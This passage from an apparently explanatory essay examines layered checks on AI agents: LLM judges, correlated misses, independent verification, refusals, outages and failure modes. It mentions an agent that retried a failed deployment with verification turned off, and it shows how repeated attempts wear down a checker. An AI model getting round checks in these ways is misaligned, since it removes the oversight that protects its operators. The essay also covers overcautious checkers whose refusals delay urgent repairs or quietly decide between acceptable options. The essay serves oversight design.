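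The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but its error rate of 3% was wrong. At that rate, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes (3% of 600), less than the 27 minutes needed to check all nine figures. At 30%, the expected loss is 180 minutes. In every brief where the reviewer looked at a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected that figure.

In a third version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the track record as unverified. It let through 7 of the 12. In 26 of the 40 briefs, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but checked nothing. The pilots had similarly known that one fire message was not enough, and acted on it anyway.

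The experiment used one model, with its costs written into its instructions, so another reviewer might behave differently. But the company can easily avoid the danger, because it doesn't need to tell a second reviewer what the first one concluded or how reliable it has been. If the reviewer needs an error rate to budget its effort, it should get the rate that remains after the first check, for the kind of proposal under review. An overall rate would understate the danger in the cases that the checker cannot detect.

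### Planting known errors

The company can also put known errors into the queue, as it might already do to find out whether the checker's output is advisory. Doing this continually may help keep the engineer attentive, because the engineer sees dangerous proposals more often and learns how many got through.

The evidence that planting errors helps is indirect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people searching for rare targets missed fewer of them after false feedback about their own error rates. Planted errors would let a company give true feedback instead, and give it regularly. Regular feedback may matter because attention fades, as it did among Anthropic's testers over a long session.

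Lijo's model gives a rough estimate of how much reading time planted errors add. In the example, the engineer faced 910 proposals with 10 real dangers. If the company plants 40 more, and the engineer has as much reason to catch a planted error as a real one, the best reading time rises from 1.3 minutes per proposal to about 9. The engineer then misses between one and two of the real dangers, down from almost eight. But reading takes about 145 hours, up from 20, so the company loses most of the time the checker had saved. If missing a planted error has no consequences, an engineer who is short of time has little reason to look for one.

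The kind of error planted also matters. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures from another company's accounts, which leave a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If the queue were full of obvious errors, the engineer would catch most of them but learn to look for the wrong things. The most useful errors to plant are ones the checker has passed, such as the deletion of an inactive account that is still under contract.

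## Shared errors and the independence of the checker

An engineer who reads as carefully as ever may still miss an unusually large share of the faulty proposals that the checker passes, because a proposal that fools a model may also fool a person. The value of a second check therefore depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same cases. Organisations that build software for spacecraft and other critical systems try to avoid shared mistakes by separating the people who check a program from the people who write it.

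### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers call this practice independent verification and validation (IV&V). IEEE, a professional association for engineers, describes it in its standard 1012. The edition that IEEE (2005) published lists three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They use their own tools, or first test any shared tools for errors that could hide errors in the program.
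- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the check. It chooses what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the budget, so they can't divert the money when a project runs late.

IEEE (2025) has since replaced that edition with 1012-2024. *SWE-141*, in NASA's software handbook, uses the same three kinds and requires IV&V for several categories of project, including human spaceflight and projects that cost over $1 billion. NASA also rules out checking bodies that belong to a company associated with the developer. The US National Academies call independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and describe it as the checking team's freedom to work without interference.

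For an LLM judge, the three kinds of independence depend on who built it, who chooses what it sees and who pays for it. Claude Code's classifier and Codex's reviewer would both fail NASA's test, because the company that built each agent also built its checker. The closest arrangement in IEEE's scheme is "internal" IV&V, in which a developer checks its own work, preferably with different staff. IEEE warns that such checkers may share the assumptions that led the developers to miss an error, but accepts that they benefit from knowing the system well.

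In the database example, the company might buy its checker from a different vendor and still let the agent's team write the checker's instructions and choose its inputs. If that team hasn't thought about contracts, neither the agent nor the checker will receive them. The team might also pay for each call to the checker out of its own budget, which gives it a reason to switch to a cheaper model or send shorter inputs when money is tight.

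These arrangements protect a check from pressure and conflicts of interest, but they can't guarantee that two reviewers miss different cases. Two models from unrelated vendors, run by separate departments on separate budgets, may still both approve the same harmful deletion.

### How often both reviewers miss

Suppose one reviewer misses a share p of dangerous proposals and another misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a share pq. In general, the share that both miss is

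pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two reviewers miss exactly the same proposals. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The square root is the product of the standard deviations of the two reviewers' misses, and φ times that product is the amount by which joint misses exceed pq.

With the miss rates from the first example, 5% for the engineer and 7.7% for the checker, the formula gives:

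| Correlation of misses (φ) | Both miss, per 1,000 dangerous proposals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 27 |
| 0.79 | 50 |

In the last row, which is the worst case for these miss rates, the checker passes every dangerous proposal that the engineer would miss, so adding it achieves nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the engineer misses about 12.5% of the dangerous proposals that the checker passes, instead of 5%, while being just as attentive as before.

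A small correlation between two reviewers' errors increases the rate at which both miss the same dangerous proposal, and the proportional increase is larger when both reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of dangerous proposals would both miss 1 in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about 11 in 10,000. A company that multiplies two low miss rates can underestimate the joint rate by a factor of about ten.

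### Why separate reviewers fail on the same cases

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why reviewers who never confer still usually make related mistakes. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the computer takes a vote among the results.

Their explanation is that some cases are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on case x, if we pick the program at random from all those that a team might have written. Two separately written programs both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the chance that both fail is

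E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is what the joint failure rate would be if the failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across cases, which is positive unless every case is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 dangerous proposals are easy and 100 are hard, and that each of two reviewers misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 5% overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 2.5 of the 1,000 proposals, but here both miss about 17, nearly all of them hard. Adding a third reviewer with the same miss rates would reduce this to about 7, whereas three reviewers whose misses were unrelated would all miss only about 1 in 8,000. The shared misses don't come from copying or pressure, so separate departments and budgets would not help.

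The result is different if the reviewers find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989, replacing the variance with the covariance between the two reviewers' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose the engineer misses 41% of very long proposals and the checker misses 41% of proposals whose danger depends on a contract. Each kind makes up a tenth of the total, and each reviewer misses 1% of everything else. Each still misses 5% overall, but they now both miss fewer than 1 in 1,000. The company should therefore look for a checker that is good at the cases the engineer finds hard, which may not be the checker with the lowest overall miss rate.

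Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. More than one version failed on 1,255 of those cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusion covered only the one problem they had set the programmers, so a company can't use it to predict how large the correlation will be elsewhere.

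Few organisations outside safety-critical fields used N-version programming, because several versions of a program cost several times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again now that language models write programs cheaply. A second or third LLM judge is also cheap to add, but the judges can still make the same errors on hard cases.

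Testing can also make two reviewers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how removing faults makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If the database company trains its engineer and tunes its checker on the same 200 planted errors, both will improve, but both may end up missing the kinds of errors those 200 leave out.

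### The overlap in Anthropic's tester study

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers offers a rare chance to see whether people and a model miss the same dangerous commands. Apart from the totals, Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
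|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The percentages and correlation below are calculated from this table, and Anthropic did not report them. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5.2% of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, not 6. The correlation between the two sets of misses (φ) is about 0.09.

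This φ is small, but it is more than half of the maximum possible here, which is about 0.14. The maximum is low because the testers missed 86% of the commands and the classifier missed 11%, so their misses could not match closely. The 5.2% is uncertain because the smallest group had only six commands, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

The study can't explain the pattern. The testers were approving requests in manual mode, so they weren't relying on a pass from the classifier. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed looked more ordinary to everyone, which would fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, or perhaps a few unusual commands account for most of the 110 joint misses. Anthropic gave no breakdown by command, so nobody outside the company can check either explanation. If the vendor used the same few commands repeatedly, the 1,053 trials also provide less evidence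 than 1,053 independent trials would.

If a pipeline had required both the tester and the classifier to allow each command, 110 dangerous commands would have run, compared with 116 under the classifier alone. The testers would have added little, mainly because they stopped so few commands of any kind, and somewhat because they tended to miss the same dangerous commands as the classifier. If the classifier broke and allowed everything, the tester would still be in place, but 910 dangerous commands would run instead of 110.

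### How many judges is a panel worth?

A company that distrusts a single LLM judge might use several. To measure how much this helps, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if its label differed from the most common human one.

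Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Averaging the votes of k independent judges divides the variance by k. If the judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ̄, averaging divides the variance only by k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄). Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation brings the total closer to 1/0.391, or about 2.6, but never above it.

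The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Each judge was wrong about 32% of the time on average. With that error rate, two independent judges would both have been wrong on about 105 pairs, three on about 34, and nine on far fewer than one. By this measure too, the panel was equivalent to between two and three independent judges. For a company that lets any judge veto an action, the number of pairs all the judges got wrong is more useful than the number of effective votes, because a dangerous action gets through only if every judge misses it.

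Some of the pairs were ambiguous, and the most common human answer may not always have been right. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. The models' shared mistakes were therefore mostly not explained by what people find hard. This is mildly encouraging for a company that pairs a model with an engineer, but Kohli did not measure how often an individual person and a model make the same mistake.

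Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation in a different task, choosing the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) two styles of instruction each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that the 3.5 figure measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

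Both studies count every kind of error, but a company that relies on a checker to stop harm is mainly concerned with misses. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, looked only at misses. They took true factual claims, changed a number or a name in each, and asked three small models to judge from memory whether the altered claims were correct. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names.

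Zhou and Lin then excluded the claims that a stronger model had also failed to recognise as false, since some might have been too obscure. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the remaining false claims with altered numbers, about three times the rate expected from independent judges. All three accepted only 3.1% of those with altered names, but that was 18 times the expected rate.

These results expose a weakness in a common design, in which the models decide when they agree and a person decides when they don't. In Zhou and Lin's tests on altered numbers, a majority of the judges accepted 42.7% of the false claims. Sending only the disagreements for a better check reduced this to 20.1%. The remaining errors were all unanimous, so no rule based on disagreement could have found them.

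None of the three studies tested reviewers on approving actions. Judges in a labelling task all read the same short text, and the answer usually depends on that text or on general knowledge. Whether a deletion is dangerous may depend on files and contracts that only some reviewers have. Kohli notes that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review. Figures such as 0.2 or 0.4 give the database company a reason to measure the overlap between its own reviewers, but it should not use them as an estimate of that overlap.

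### Choosing a different model

The evidence that a model from another company will make different errors is weak. In Kohli's study, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped even more among recent leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model overlapped much less, with an average correlation of 0.07.

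This raises the possibility that a weaker model could be the better second check. The table treats the error rates in Hossain and colleagues' study as miss rates and applies the formula for joint misses. In each row, the first judge is a leading model that misses 8%:

| Second judge | Its own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 48 |
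| Small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 36 |
| A leading model with unrelated errors | 8% | 0 | 6 |

On these figures, the small model stops more of what the first judge misses, although it is wrong four times as often. But if it also refuses a third of harmless proposals, few companies would accept it. The last row shows how much better a strong judge with unrelated errors would be, but the errors of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were far from unrelated.

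Easier ways of varying the judges did even less to reduce shared errors. Judges with different styles of instruction shared as many errors as judges with the same style. The errors of two copies of a model that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Kohli also reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and changed the models' randomness setting, but these changes had almost no effect. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46.

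### Changing what the checker sees

Zhou and Lin got a much larger improvement by keeping the same three models as judges and giving them a trusted reference passage for each claim. The share of false claims that all three accepted fell from 15.9% to zero for altered numbers, and from 3.1% to zero for altered names.

That test was easy because each false claim differed from its reference by one detail. On 190 false scientific claims that required the judges to interpret a published abstract, the number that all three accepted still fell from 10 to zero. Some correlation remained (0.11), so the evidence reduced shared misses but did not make the judges independent.

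The benefit came from giving each judge a way to find out what was true, not from giving the judges different views of the case, since all three received the same reference. In the database example, one judge with the list of active contracts may be more useful than five judges that have only the text of the command.

Poor evidence helps less, mainly because it makes judges reject more true claims. When Zhou and Lin used a basic search program to find references for the scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%. But the share of true claims the panel accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%.

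A reference can distract a judge from other kinds of error. Some of the false claims contradicted themselves, so a careful reader could reject them without a reference. Judges without a reference accepted 1.3% of these claims, while judges who had one for every claim accepted 13.8%. Zhou and Lin avoid this problem by using the reference only to review claims that the panel has already accepted. This review can overturn an acceptance but never a rejection.

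New evidence can also create a shared weakness. Suppose the checker and the engineer's screen both read the same table of contracts, which has not been updated for a month. A customer who signed last week will look inactive to both, however different their reasoning is. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail on the same case. IEEE similarly says that the most important precaution with well-established tools is to verify the input data. The company could let the checker read the table while the engineer consults the billing system, so that an error in one source would not mislead both.

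### Withholding the proposer's explanations

All the reviewers may rely on the agent's own account of a proposal. If the agent writes that it has "removed 4,000 test accounts", an engineer and a checker who both start from that sentence may never verify that the accounts were test accounts. IEEE's requirement that checkers form their own understanding of the problem is meant to prevent this, and it is one reason to withhold the agent's explanations from the checker, as Claude Code does with its classifier.

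Explanations often contain facts the checker needs, so the company can separate the facts from the arguments. It can give the checker the user's original request, the exact command and the database's own count of affected accounts, but not the agent's reasons for thinking the deletion is safe. The request has to come from the user's own message, because a paraphrase by the agent could pass on a misunderstanding.

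The engineer may still need to see the explanation to question it. The company might then show the engineer everything and give the checker only the facts, so that a persuasive but mistaken explanation could influence only the engineer. Liu and Gao's results on false reassurances suggest that asking a model to ignore an explanation it has already read would be less reliable than withholding it.

### A simple check that may be perfect

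Each of these changes may lower the correlation, but the company would struggle to prove that it is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dangerous proposals get past both reviewers, it would have to plant about 30,000 of them and have none get past both. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

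Bev Littlewood and John Rushby offered a way around the problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a safety system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that, after thorough analysis, engineers can reasonably believe it has no faults and will never fail. They can't be certain of this, so they assign a probability that it is imperfect.

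Let p be the chance that A fails on a given case, and let r be the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance that the system fails on a given case is then at most

p × r

The multiplication is valid here because whether B contains a fault is settled before any case arrives and doesn't depend on how hard the case is. Eckhardt and Lee's objection therefore doesn't apply. It concerns multiplying two miss rates, which is generally invalid because a case that A fails on is probably hard, so another fallible reviewer is more likely to fail on it too.

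In the database example, channel A could be the engineer and channel B could be a short program that blocks the deletion of any account with an active contract. If the engineer misses 5% of such deletions and the company believes there is a 2% chance that the program has a fault, at most 1 in 1,000 should get past both on average. If channel B were instead a second fallible reviewer who missed 2% of them, as many as 20 in 1,000 could get past both, depending on how correlated the engineer's and the reviewer's misses are.

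The average of 1 in 1,000 combines two very different cases. There is a 98% chance that the program is perfect and no such deletion gets through. There is a 2% chance that it has a fault. On the pessimistic assumption that a faulty program misses every deletion the engineer misses, 50 in 1,000 then get through.

An LLM judge cannot serve as channel B. The company knows that the judge misses some dangerous proposals, so r is 1 and, under the formula, the judge adds no protection beyond the engineer's. The judge may still be useful, but the company would have to show this by measuring how often the judge and the engineer both miss the same dangerous proposal.

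The argument also depends on how well the company can estimate p and r. Both estimates may be wrong for the same reason, for example if everyone has misunderstood what counts as an active contract. The engineer would then approve the wrong deletions and the program would correctly enforce the wrong rule. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a third estimate, the chance that one such mistake defeats both channels. If the company puts that chance at 0.5%, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000, and further work on the program's code would barely reduce it. The company would do better to have someone from the contracts department read the rule.

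Even a perfect program enforces only the rule it was given. The rule about contracts doesn't stop a deletion that breaks a different promise to a customer, and a program written to cover every promise would soon become too complex for anyone to trust that it had no errors. The company can write a few exact rules for the worst harms that it can define precisely, and use the LLM judge for dangers that can't be written as rules.

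## Refusals, false alarms and outages

Even if a program enforces the contract rule perfectly, the agent still has a task to finish after the program blocks a deletion. The veto rule guarantees only that adding the checker doesn't allow any new actions. It doesn't cover what the agent does after a refusal, how necessary work gets done if the checker blocks it, or what happens when the checker breaks down.

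### Trying again

After a refusal, the agent can stop, ask a person, look for another way to do the task, or submit the same action again. Stopping leaves the task undone, and asking returns the decision to the engineer. Another way of doing the task is useful if it is safer, but it may just avoid the check. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent's deployment failed a check, and the agent tried again with verification turned off.

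Repetition weakens a checker even if the agent is not trying to get around it. Suppose each attempt at a dangerous action has a 5% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The table compares this with two other possibilities. In one, the checker always gives the same verdict on the same action. In the other, the chance of passing rises by two percentage points with each attempt.

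| Attempts | Same verdict every time | Independent attempts | Rising chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 78% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | over 99% |

A fixed rule behaves like the first column of results. Jing's LLM judges often changed their verdict on an unchanged action, so trying again is worthwhile, but a judge may also refuse some actions every time. The last column roughly represents an agent that revises its proposal after each refusal. Coding agents receive the reason for a refusal so that they can remove the danger, but they may remove only the feature that the checker objected to.

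A cap on refusals limits the damage in all but the first case. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14% with a cap of 3 and 64% with a cap of 20. Claude Code and Codex both cap consecutive refusals, but one approved harmless action resets that count, so each also has a wider limit. OpenAI sets the wider limit in Codex at 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews.

The cap involves a trade-off. Anthropic's engineers point out that a false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent reconsiders and finds another path. But retrying also gives a dangerous action another chance. The database company could reduce this conflict by counting refusals for each set of accounts, across sessions and regardless of how the agent words the command. After two refusals, any further change to those accounts would go to the engineer.

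### When the refusal does the harm

Suppose a faulty billing program is overcharging 200 customers a minute. After 45 minutes, the agent finds the fault and proposes to switch the program off and reverse the 9,000 wrong charges. The checker refuses, because a change to 9,000 accounts looks dangerous. It takes 90 minutes to find an engineer and a second person with the authority to overrule the checker, and by then the program has overcharged another 18,000 customers.

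The veto worked as designed, and no unapproved change ran. In the company's statistics, this refusal counts as one false alarm, the same as a refused column rename. The false-alarm rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm refusals do, and the company should also record how long each refusal delayed the work and what harm the delay caused.

Refusals can also determine which of several acceptable actions the company takes. Suppose the company could reasonably delete 4,000 unused accounts, move them to a cheap archive, or keep them and pay for the storage, and the engineer would approve any of these. If the checker refuses both deletion and archiving, the company keeps the accounts, so the checker has made the choice even though it has no power to approve anything.

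The checker can't bring about anything the engineer would reject, but it can determine which of the options the engineer would accept are carried out. It can do this without having a preference. A judge that treats every command that removes rows from a live table as risky will refuse both options year after year, and the company will keep paying for storage that nobody decided to buy.

The overall false-alarm rate may not reveal the problem. If such proposals make up 5 in every 1,000, refusing all of them adds only half a percentage point. The company would do better to sort the refusals by type and look for reasonable options that never pass. If the checker filters proposals before they reach the engineer, the engineer sees only the surviving option and may not know that there were others. The engineer should also see the refused alternatives, with the reason for each refusal.

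### When danger is rare

If dangerous actions are rare, most refusals will be mistakes even if the checker is good. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate for auto mode. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a checker with those rates will refuse 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in a million. It will also refuse 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 4,000. About 2% of the refusals (83 of about 4,083) are therefore correct.

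In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

The result depends heavily on d, which the company may not know:

| Dangerous actions | Correct refusals per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
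| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises the share of refusals that are correct. If 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous, a checker that missed none of them would still be right in only 2.4% of its refusals. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.04% would raise the share to 17%.

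A checker that is usually wrong when it refuses can still be worth having. At 1 in 10,000, it raises about 48 false alarms for each dangerous action it stops, so it prevents more harm than it causes if a dangerous action is more than 48 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. Deleting live accounts easily does more harm than 48 short delays, but the billing repair shows that some mistaken refusals also do a lot of harm.

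Frequent false alarms give the engineers who handle refusals a reason to stop reading them. If 98% of refusals are false alarms, an engineer who overrides every one without reading it will usually be right and will save a good deal of work, but will also release every dangerous action that the checker caught.

### How doctors treat drug alerts

Hospitals have measured for years how often doctors override automated warnings. Prescribing software shows an alert when a drug may interact badly with another that the patient takes, and the doctor can usually override it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of drug-interaction alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that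 doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% even of the 38,409 alerts that the software rated "very severe".

Many of these overrides were probably right. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors may also override an alert and still act on it. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%), though the reasons alone don't show whether they did so.

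*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 alert overrides in primary care and judged 158 of them, nearly a third, inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the proportion may be lower among other prescribers. Across the studies in the review, the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

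If the database engineer overrode 88.2% of refusals regardless of merit, only about 10 of the 83 dangerous actions the checker caught would stay blocked. The combined miss rate of the checker and engineer would be about 90%, although the checker's own miss rate would still be 17%.

The company could group its refusals by cause and fix the most common causes. This would probably help more than asking the engineer to take refusals more seriously. At the teaching hospital, one combination of blood thinners produced 49.8% of the alerts, so changing a single rule might have removed up to half of them. Other false alarms occurred because the software checked for interactions over too long a period or did not use measurements of the patient's heart rhythm.

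Sending fewer harmless actions to the checker could also raise the share of refusals that are correct. OpenAI advises Codex users to do this by adjusting the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, only 720 of 10,000 actions left the sandbox. If the one dangerous action is among those 720, the same error rates make about 22% of refusals correct instead of 2%. The true figure would probably be lower, because actions that leave a sandbox are harder to judge and may cause more false alarms.

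In coding agents, most refusals go back to the agent and users never see them. Users therefore don't get tired of them and are much less tempted to override the checker or switch it off. But nobody complains about mistaken refusals either, so the company has to sample refusals to find out how many were justified.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes the checker gives no verdict because it has crashed, lost its connection or taken too long. If it fails open, actions go ahead unchecked, and if it fails closed, they stop until it returns.

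Failing closed can stop far more than the actions the checker was meant to stop. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and its Bot Management component judges whether a visitor is a person or a program. As Cloudflare (2025) explained, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that this component uses. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the new file exceeded a limit in the software and caused it to crash. Visitors to customers' websites got error pages, though no attack was involved. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the failure, on 18 November 2025, lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

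Google had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Its cloud service checks requests against each customer's policies and quotas (limits on use). Google had added a new quota check two weeks earlier and released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part needed a policy change to trigger it, so it never ran during the release. Then an automated update introduced a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds and made the checking program crash repeatedly, according to the incident report quoted by Willison. Google restored service in most regions within two hours by bypassing the check, according to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. The outage also affected other companies, including GitLab, whose *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to services such as the machines that build and test customers' software.

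In its report, which Ventrata reproduces, Google promised to redesign the checking service so that it fails open. This is sensible for a quota check, because the worst likely result is that some customers briefly exceed their allowance. Failing open would be a poor choice for a check that prevents irreversible deletions.

A checker that fails open is also easy to overlook, because work continues as usual, perhaps a little faster, and nobody complains. Suppose the checker has a 17% miss rate and is unavailable 1% of the time. If outages are unrelated to danger, failing open raises the miss rate only to 17.8%. But they may well be related, because a checker is more likely to run out of time on a 3,000-line proposal than on a short one. The proposals that escape checking could therefore be the ones an engineer also finds hardest to read.

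If the same checker fails closed, the company can't change its database for about seven hours a month. With three such checkers in a row, each failing separately, the figure is about 21 hours. The repair to a broken checker may also be a change that the checker itself has to pass.

The consequences depend on whether the checker was added to the engineer or replaced the engineer:

| Checker's role | Fails open | Fails closed |
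|---|---|---|
| Veto after the engineer's approval | The engineer alone decides | No change runs |
| Automatic approval | Every change runs | No change runs unless a person takes over |

In the veto arrangement, failing open returns the company to its baseline only if the engineer still reads as carefully as before, so an engineer who has come to rely on the checker needs to know at once when it is down. With automatic approval, failing open leaves no safeguard.

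While the checker is down, the company could let small, reversible changes go ahead with an alarm and a record, but hold deletions until it returns. For urgent repairs, it could have a "break glass" procedure, an emergency bypass that two named people must authorise and that expires after an hour. After its outages, Cloudflare revised its break-glass procedures and took steps to make configuration changes safer and to limit how far a failure spreads.

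The agent also needs to know whether the checker refused an action or didn't answer. Codex reports refusals and timeouts separately, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that an action is unsafe. Without that distinction, an agent might abandon a sound repair because the checker was slow.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show how a protective function can itself cause harm when its designers have thought mainly about the danger it prevents. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changes how it handles when its nose is high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. It was meant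 to reverse this when the angle fell again.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor in use gave a false high reading because a repair shop had miscalibrated it, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but when they released the switches, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, whatever its position. By the end, the flight recorder showed 103 pounds of force on the controls, and the crew could not hold altitude.

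The design depended on pilots to recognise the fault and respond in time. According to the Indonesian investigators' report, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler, reliance on one sensor was "deemed appropriate" because of incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond.

One crew did manage this fault, on the same aircraft's previous flight. The captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and the crew flew on by hand. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, adds that a third pilot in the observer's seat had warned them that the aircraft was diving. When the captain turned the motor back on, the nose went down again. After landing, the captain's report mentioned several warnings but not the runaway stabiliser or how he had stopped it, and the switches were returned to normal for the next crew.

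The FAA concluded from that flight that an average crew could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. It ordered airlines to follow a revised procedure while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after four MCAS activations. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* attributes the activations to an invalid reading from the left sensor. DW reported that the two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators still disagree about the pilots' role in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report blamed only Boeing, and French and US investigators sharply criticised it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

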